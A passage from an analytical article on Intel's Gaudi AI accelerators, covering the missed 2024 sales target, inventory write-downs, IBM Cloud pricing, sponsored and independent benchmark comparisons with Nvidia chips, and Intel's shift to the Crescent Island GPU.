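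The largest Gaudi installation Intel had described used the older Gaudi 2. In October 2023, Gelsinger and Zinsner said that Intel was building a supercomputer with 4,000 of the chips with Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. That is 500 baseboards, worth $32.5 million at the list price Intel later published. Intel would have needed about fifteen deals of that size to reach $500 million.

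### How the target came about

Intel's public optimism began in July 2023, when Gelsinger and Zinsner put its sales pipeline through 2024, the total value of possible sales under discussion, at over $1 billion. The pipeline included Intel's Flex and Max GPUs, but Gaudi made up most of it.

Intel was divided internally over its AI-chip sales projection, according to Reuters' *A year on, Intel's touted AI-chip deals have fallen short* (2024). Teams had predicted sales of at most $500 million. One source said Gelsinger rejected this as too low and wanted a projection of at least $1 billion, given how much Nvidia was selling. Two sources said Intel had not secured enough manufacturing capacity from TSMC to supply that many chips. Intel replied that Gelsinger had described the prospective deals accurately and that "no company converts 100% of its pipeline into revenue".

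That October, Gelsinger said the pipeline had nearly doubled in 90 days. His prepared remarks gave no dollar amount, but the increase implied a total close to $2 billion, which The Next Platform later gave as Intel's October number. CRN's *Intel: AI Chip Sales To 'Meaningfully' Rev Up* (2024) reported that the total had passed $2 billion by January 2024 and that Intel was increasing supply of both Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3.

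Gelsinger gave the first revenue forecast on 25 April 2024, saying he expected over $500 million from accelerators in the second half of the year. This was about a quarter of the pipeline and matched the ceiling that, according to Reuters, his teams had given him earlier. By October he was describing the target as $500 million from Gaudi for all of 2024, and Intel missed it even with the first half of the year included.

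The Next Platform calculated in June that $500 million would buy 4,000 Gaudi 3 baseboards, or 32,000 chips, at list price. AMD was then forecasting $4 billion in sales of its AI GPUs for the year, and the site thought Nvidia could sell $100 billion worth or more. Intel was therefore aiming for an eighth of AMD's expected sales and about half a percent of Nvidia's.

### Unsold chips

Intel did not say how far Gaudi sales fell short of the $500 million target. It reported them only as part of its data centre division, which had revenue of $3.3 billion in the third quarter, up 9% from a year earlier (Intel, 2024). In their October remarks, Gelsinger and Zinsner credited the division's growth since the previous quarter to better demand for traditional servers.

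Gaudi sales appear to have grown little, if at all, in 2024. The division's revenue rose by $182 million that year. In its annual report, Intel attributed the increase mainly to servers. Unless revenue from another of the division's products fell, accelerators can have contributed only a small part of the increase.

Intel took $922 million in charges on Gaudi inventory in 2024, including the $300 million write-down in the third quarter. A company writes down inventory when it no longer expects to recover what it paid for it. The division's operating profit for the year was $1.34 billion, and would have been about $2.26 billion without these charges.

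The $922 million in charges also suggests that Intel had ordered far more stock than it needed to meet its $500 million target, unless it was selling Gaudi below cost. Inventory is normally valued at cost, so chips that would sell for $500 million should appear in the accounts at less than that. Intel did not break the total down by chip generation, or into finished chips and parts. One plausible explanation is that it bought supply for the $2 billion pipeline and then failed to turn enough of that pipeline into orders.

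In October 2023, Gelsinger worried about having enough chips to meet demand, but a year later Intel had too many. That surplus counts against The Next Platform's view that almost any capable chip would sell because Nvidia GPUs were in short supply.

### Gelsinger's two explanations

Gelsinger blamed the slow uptake on the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and on "software ease-of-use".

The move from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 probably hurt sales. Customers knew from April that a much faster chip was coming, and from June what it would cost. A Gaudi 3 board cost 1.9 times as much as a Gaudi 2 board, but each Gaudi 3 chip produced 2.9 times as many tokens per second in the Llama 2 70B test that Intel presented in August, so customers who could wait had a good reason to. Gaudi 3 formally launched on 24 September, leaving only about three months of the year to sell it in volume.

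However, Intel knew nearly all of this when it made the forecast. Gelsinger gave the $500 million figure 16 days after announcing Gaudi 3. By June Intel was planning to launch the chip in the third quarter, and it did so four days before the quarter ended. Launching that late in the quarter may have lost Intel some sales, but the company had expected the transition, which therefore explains the slow sales better than it explains the high forecast.

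The software explanation has some independent support. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (Chitty-Venkata, Raskar and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on seven kinds of accelerator at Argonne National Laboratory, with prompt and answer lengths from 128 to 2,048 tokens and 1, 16, 32 or 64 simultaneous requests. On models of around 7 billion parameters, Gaudi 2 was faster than Nvidia's A100. The researchers attributed this to efficient matrix multiplication and to Gaudi's ability to run its two kinds of engine at the same time.

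But in several tests with 32 or 64 requests, Gaudi 2 ran out of memory. It ran out sooner than other accelerators running the same model, even though it has 96 GB of memory and the A100s in the study had only 40 GB. Capacity alone can't explain this, so the cause was probably how the software used the memory. The researchers describe how vLLM, an open-source inference program, stores each request's cache in small blocks instead of one large piece, which leaves fewer unusable gaps. They did not establish whether a problem like this caused Gaudi 2's failures. They also found that Gaudi 2 supported fewer inference programs than Nvidia's GPUs did.

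Chitty-Venkata and colleagues ran Gaudi 2 without special optimisation settings, and an expert might have avoided some of the failures. That is a flaw in measuring the chip's best speed, but it is close to the right test of ease of use, because a new customer would start with the same setup. Inference servers are also most profitable when they process large batches, so a chip that fails at 32 requests loses much of its price advantage. These Gaudi 2 results do not show how much of the problem remained on Gaudi 3, which has a third more memory and got newer software.

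Software also seems to explain the miss better than price does. By Intel's own measurements, Gaudi 3 was good value for money, but too few customers bought it to meet Intel's target. The list price leaves out the expense of adapting and debugging software, which buyers may have judged larger than the saving. They also knew that Gaudi 3 was the last of its line, so some of that work might not carry over to Falcon Shores.

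Intel's shares rose by about 5% the morning after the news on a good forecast for total revenue, Reuters reported, though they were still down by more than half for the year. Analysts were more critical than investors, and Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Gelsinger, "What is Intel's AI strategy right now?"

Gelsinger's answer was "CPU plus Gaudi", according to Constellation Research's *Intel defends Gaudi 3 as it misses 2024 sales targets* (2024). He expected businesses to use AI mostly for inference, with Intel's CPUs handling databases and related work alongside the accelerator. A year earlier he had presented Gaudi as a chip for developers working with "multi-trillion parameter frontier models in the cloud".

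## 2025 and 2026: IBM Cloud, test results and Intel's change of plan

IBM began renting out Gaudi 3 on 31 March 2025, at $60 an hour for a server with eight chips. A server with eight Nvidia H100s or H200s cost $85 an hour on the same cloud. In a study that Intel commissioned, Gaudi 3 beat the H200 by as much as 55% in some tests and trailed it by about a third in others. Independent measurements are scarce. By the time IBM's service opened, Intel had decided not to sell Falcon Shores, Gaudi 3's planned successor, and it later moved to a line of GPUs.

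### Gaudi 3 on IBM Cloud

Intel and IBM agreed in August 2024 that IBM would offer Gaudi 3 as a cloud service. Sethi (2025), in *Intel and IBM Announce the Availability of Intel Gaudi 3 AI Accelerators*, announced that the service was available in Frankfurt and Washington, D.C., with Dallas planned for the second quarter. At first customers could only rent a virtual server and install their own software. IBM scheduled support for its managed container service and its watsonx.ai development tools for the second quarter, and ready-made installation templates for the second half of the year.

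Renting made it much cheaper to find out whether a model would run well on Gaudi. A company could test its software for 100 hours for about $6,000 instead of buying a server for $250,000. But Sethi quoted only two launch partners, IBM-owned Red Hat and the IT services company Wipro, and neither described a workload running on the chip.

There is no sign that a larger cloud company, such as Amazon, followed IBM in offering Gaudi 3. Researchers in San Diego who published measurements of the chip that July got access to it through IBM. It is unclear whether IBM was still taking new Gaudi 3 customers at the end of the year.

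### Signal65's first study

Most of the published comparisons from 2025 come from Signal65. Signal65 is a testing team within the Futurum Group, a research and advisory company, according to Techstrong TV's *Intel Gaudi 3 AI Performance Testing with Signal65*.

*The New AI Accelerator Economic Landscape* (Fellows, 2025) compared Gaudi 3 with the H100, running Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on one chip and Llama 3.1 70B on eight. Each chip ran its maker's inference software, with batch sizes chosen to maximise throughput. Prompts and answers were 128 or 2,048 tokens long. Intel distributes the paper, which does not state who paid for the work.

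Gaudi 3 ranged from 15% slower than the H100 to 30% faster. It did best with short prompts and long answers, and worst with long prompts and short answers. Most of the tests used 16-bit numbers, the format in which Gaudi 3's peak speed is at least 70% higher than the H100's. Long prompts depend mainly on arithmetic speed, so Gaudi 3 should have won those tests easily. Its software probably left much of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

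Fellows also reported that Gaudi 3 did between 1.1 and 2.5 times as much work per dollar as the H100. The calculation used a reseller's quote of $300,107 for the H100 server. For the Gaudi 3 server, Fellows added Intel's list price of $125,000 for eight chips to the $32,613 price of the same machine without its GPUs. So only the Nvidia price included a reseller's markup on the accelerators.

At those prices, the H100 server costs 1.9 times as much as the Gaudi 3 server. Multiplying that ratio by the speed range gives Gaudi 3 an advantage of 1.6 to 2.5 times in work per dollar, which matches the top of the reported range but not the bottom. With The Next Platform's estimates for complete servers ($275,000 for Gaudi 3 and $375,000 for the H100), the advantage would be smaller, at about 1.2 to 1.8 times.

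### The IBM Cloud study

*Intel Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator at Scale on IBM Cloud* (Lewis, 2025) reports tests of all three chips on IBM's servers between 20 March and 11 April 2025. Signal65 discloses that Intel commissioned the study. The servers had the same number of virtual processor cores, the same amount of main memory and the same version of the inference program vLLM. The tests used IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B on one chip each, and an FP8 version of Llama 3.1 405B on eight. Prompts ranged from 128 to 4,096 tokens, answers from 128 to 2,048 tokens, and batches from 32 to 256 requests.

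The study's summary says Gaudi 3 produced "up to 43%" more tokens per second than the H200, a figure from tests of Granite with short prompts and answers. But the largest lead in the study was 55%, on Mixtral.

IBM's price ratio was 85/60, or about 1.42. On Llama 3.1 405B, a 36% speed advantage gives 1.36 × 1.42 = 1.93 times as many tokens per dollar, in line with the 92% advantage Lewis reports. Lewis often calls Gaudi 3 "competitive" without giving its speed, so the last three speeds in this table were calculated by dividing the reported tokens-per-dollar ratio by the price ratio.

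| Model (tokens in / out), batch size | Gaudi 3's speed relative to the H200 | Tokens per dollar relative to the H200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B (4,096 / 128), 32 | 1.55 | 2.20 |
| Granite 8B (128 / 128), 256 | 1.43 | 2.03 |
| Llama 405B (4,096 / 2,048), 256 | 1.36 | 1.92 |
| Granite 8B (1,024 / 1,024), lowest result | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| Llama 405B (4,096 / 2,048), lowest result | 0.83 | 1.17 |
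| Mixtral 8x7B (4,096 / 2,048), lowest result | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Gaudi 3 produced more tokens per dollar than the H200 whenever it ran at more than 71% of the H200's speed, which it did in nearly all the reported tests. The exceptions were two Mixtral tests with long prompts and long answers, where it produced at most about 4% fewer tokens per dollar.

However, the discount is relative to what IBM charged for Nvidia hardware. IBM's $85 works out to $10.63 per GPU per hour. By November 2026, an H100 rented elsewhere for a reported $3.50 an hour, so eight cost $28 an hour, less than half of IBM's 2025 price for eight Gaudi 3s. Rental prices may have fallen considerably in between, but a customer free to choose any cloud would also have compared IBM's prices with those of other providers.

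The results also depend on the software. Running the same program on every chip is a reasonable test, but Nvidia's customers can also use its own inference software, TensorRT-LLM. In October 2024, Intel reported that Gaudi 3 averaged 0.77 times the H200's speed when compared with Nvidia's published results for that software. At IBM's prices, Gaudi 3 would then produce only 9% more tokens per dollar. The models and software releases differed, so this does not refute Lewis's results, but it suggests that a customer with well-tuned Nvidia software would have saved much less than the headline figures imply.

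### Why the H100 fell so far behind on Llama 405B

Gaudi 3's largest lead in the study was over the older H100. On Llama 405B with 4,096 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens, Gaudi 3 was 55% faster with a batch of 32 requests and more than three times as fast with a batch of 256. With the larger batch, it also produced 335% more tokens per dollar.

Lewis attributes the H100's trouble to having too little memory for the requests' caches. In FP8 the model's parameters take up about 405 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB between them, which leaves 235 GB, while eight Gaudi 3s have 1,024 GB, which leaves 619 GB.

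The size of the cache follows from the model's design. For every token, each of its 126 layers stores keys and values for eight "heads" of 128 numbers each:

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 = 258,048 numbers per token

At two bytes per number, that is about 0.52 MB. A request with 6,144 tokens of prompt and answer needs about 3.2 GB by the time it finishes. The H100 server has room for at most 74 such requests and the Gaudi 3 server for 195, before allowing for working memory. When the cache is full, vLLM has to set some requests aside and recompute their caches later.

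This explains most of the gap at 256 requests but not the 55% gap at 32, where the caches need only about 100 GB and fit on either server. Capacity also can't explain Gaudi 3's 36% lead over the H200, since eight H200s have even more memory, 1,128 GB. vLLM may have run this FP8 model less efficiently on Nvidia's chips.

In December 2025, AI Magazine (2025) listed Gaudi 3 as having "92% better performance-per-dollar" than the H200, crediting Signal65. The article omitted Signal65's qualifier "up to" and did not mention that Intel had commissioned the study.

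### Independent results and MLPerf

The best independent measurements of Gaudi 3 are in *Performance Optimization and Comparative Analysis of Generative AI Models on Advanced Accelerators* (Nanda, Hernandez Nicolau and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at the University of California San Diego and its supercomputer centre, which runs Voyager, a machine with 42 Gaudi servers. They had limited access to Gaudi 3 and tested only a few tasks.

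One test was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised data. In fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 392,000 psychology questions and answers, Gaudi 3 was between 1.8 and a little over 2 times as fast as Gaudi 2. That is a solid gain, but smaller than the increase in hardware, since Gaudi 3 has four times as many matrix engines and 2.7 times as many programmable cores.

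The other was training a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to sharpen pictures of galactic dust. Here Gaudi 2 was about four times as fast as the first Gaudi, but Gaudi 3 brought no comparable improvement. Nanda and colleagues do not explain why, but they mention that the model could not run in the software's default, optimised mode on Gaudi and had to use an older one, which may have limited the newer chip's speed.

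These results show that a real user could get a large improvement from Gaudi 3 on one common task. They provide little evidence of how it competes with Nvidia's chips, because the language-model tests did not compare it with the H100. Voyager's operators, who already knew how to program Gaudi, were replacing their first-generation chips with Gaudi 2 rather than Gaudi 3. Performance, cost or availability could explain that choice.

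Inflection AI, the company behind the chatbot Pi, published a more detailed account of the software problems. Gaudi didn't support some of the operations in Inflection's inference program. One workaround was to send the data to the server's CPU, do the operation there and send the result back, but this took far longer than the chip's own calculations. Inflection's engineers then rewrote the unsupported operations using ones that Gaudi ran well, which made the program about 15 times as fast. It was still slower than on an H100 at that stage, although the engineers could see how to close the gap.

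Signal65 tested popular open models, which Intel had good reason to support well. A company with its own model, by contrast, first had to find out which operations were missing.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the usual way to settle such comparisons. Companies submit results under common rules, and their rivals can inspect them. In June 2024 Intel submitted training results from 1,024 Gaudi 2 chips and promised to enter Gaudi 3 in the next inference round, but no Gaudi 3 result appears to have followed. Intel had used its MLPerf entries to promote Gaudi 2 as the only benchmarked alternative to the H100, so indifference is an unlikely reason for the absence. The software may have been unfinished, or the scores disappointing.

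### The late card and the 64-chip rack

Intel had promised the PCIe version of Gaudi 3, the card for ordinary servers, for the last quarter of 2024. It showed the card again at Computex in May 2025 and said it would be available in the second half of that year, at least six months later than planned. In December, AI Magazine listed the card as shipping in that period, with Dell among the server makers using it. The card was aimed at businesses that wanted to start with a few accelerators, the customers Gelsinger had singled out when he defended the Gaudi strategy.

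At the same show Intel presented racks holding up to 64 Gaudi 3s with a combined 8.2 TB of memory. At list price, the eight baseboards in such a rack would cost $1 million. Together, the chips alone are rated at up to 58 kilowatts, so the rack suits a specialised data centre more than an ordinary company's server room. Intel was now offering Gaudi 3, the last generation of Gaudi, at both ends of the market.

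### From Falcon Shores to the D-Series

Gelsinger left Intel in December 2024. In late January 2025, interim co-chief executive Michelle Johnston Holthaus told investors that Intel would use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip. She cited industry feedback and said Intel would concentrate on Jaguar Shores, a later design for complete racks. She said Intel had learned from Gaudi that customers wanted a whole system rather than a chip.

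The reasoning fits Gaudi's history, but cancelling Falcon Shores made Gaudi 3 harder to sell. Buyers in 2024 could at least expect Falcon Shores to follow it. Two months after the cancellation, a company considering IBM's service would have to adapt its software to a chip with no direct successor, and then probably adapt it again for a later chip.

In October 2025 Intel announced Crescent Island, a GPU for inference that would come before Jaguar Shores. Mohan and Jiang (2026) described the chip in *Crescent Island* at the Hot Chips conference the following August, and Intel launched it as the GPU D-Series in October 2026. The speed and bandwidth figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*, and the other Crescent Island figures come from Mohan and Jiang.

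| | Gaudi 3 | Crescent Island |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak FP8 speed | 1,678 TFLOPS | 1,300 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 128 GB HBM2e | 160 GB LPDDR5X on Intel's card, up to 480 GB on partners' cards |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.7 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s |
| Rated power | 900 W (module), 600 W (card) | 350 W |
| Matrix engines | 8 | 256 |

Crescent Island is slower on paper than Gaudi 3, the chip it follows, but it has more memory. It uses LPDDR5X, the low-power memory found in laptops and phones. Killian (2026), in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*, reports that the D-270 model can carry 480 GB, nearly four times as much as Gaudi 3. Intel intends the chip for AI agents, which keep long texts in memory over many steps. The D-270 can hold far more of these texts at once than Gaudi 3, but it has only 40% of the memory bandwidth, so it will write each answer more slowly when handling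 few requests at a time.

Intel also abandoned Gaudi's central design idea, which was to use a few very large matrix engines. It had argued that these save energy and are easier to keep busy than many small ones, but Crescent Island has 256 small ones spread over 32 cores. Mohan and Jiang also list dedicated hardware for functions such as exponentials, which Gaudi computes on its programmable cores. Kernels written for those cores will not run on Crescent Island, although models written in PyTorch should be easier to move.

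Intel was still selling Gaudi 3 in October 2026. But Mohan and Jiang's overview of data-centre and desktop accelerators, presented that August, omits Gaudi, though it lists Intel's GPUs and SambaNova's SN50 chip.

### A threefold speed-up for Gaudi 2

In November 2026 the company Standard Kernel used AI to rewrite software for Gaudi 2, by then a four-year-old chip. Wedelek (2026), in *W specyficznych rozwiązaniach Intel Gaudi 2 jest bardziej efektywny niż HX100*, reports that throughput on Qwen3.5-27B in FP8 rose by a factor of 2.84 in decode (writing the answer) and 3.21 in prefill (reading the prompt). MPAK (2026), in *Ускоритель Intel был в два-три раза медленнее Nvidia H100, а теперь быстрее*, reports that Gaudi 2 was two to three times slower than the H100 before the rewrite, and 60% faster in decode and 8% faster in prefill afterwards.

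The test used a narrow workload of 16 simultaneous requests of 70,000 tokens each, with the first 95% of the text identical. A server can process the shared 66,500 tokens once and reuse the result, which leaves only 3,500 new tokens to process for each request. This workload would resemble agents sharing long instructions or many questions about one document, but not most of the chat and summarising workloads in Signal65's tests.

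Wedelek gives rental prices of $0.60 an hour for a Gaudi 2 and $3.50 for an H100, and reports that the Gaudi 2 produces 9.4 times as many tokens per dollar. Most of that difference comes from the price, because the H100 costs 5.8 times as much to rent, and the rest comes from the Gaudi 2's 60% speed advantage.

The result is good evidence that Intel's software had left much of the hardware's speed unused, at least on this model. It is weaker evidence about 2024, when Intel was trying to sell the chip, because Qwen3.5 is much newer than Gaudi 2 and Intel had concentrated its tuning on the models most in demand. There was probably less speed to gain on Llama 2 at that time. Standard Kernel's method might also speed up the H100.

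The rental prices suggest that something besides slow software also put customers off. Even before the rewrite, Gaudi 2 ran at roughly 56% of the H100's decode speed, which at these prices comes to more than three times as many output tokens per dollar. If slow software had been the only problem, that advantage should have attracted enough customers to push the rent up. They seem more likely to have been put off by the work of getting a model to run at all and the risk that it would never run well. AI can now do some of that work, but a customer in 2024 would have had to pay engineers for it.
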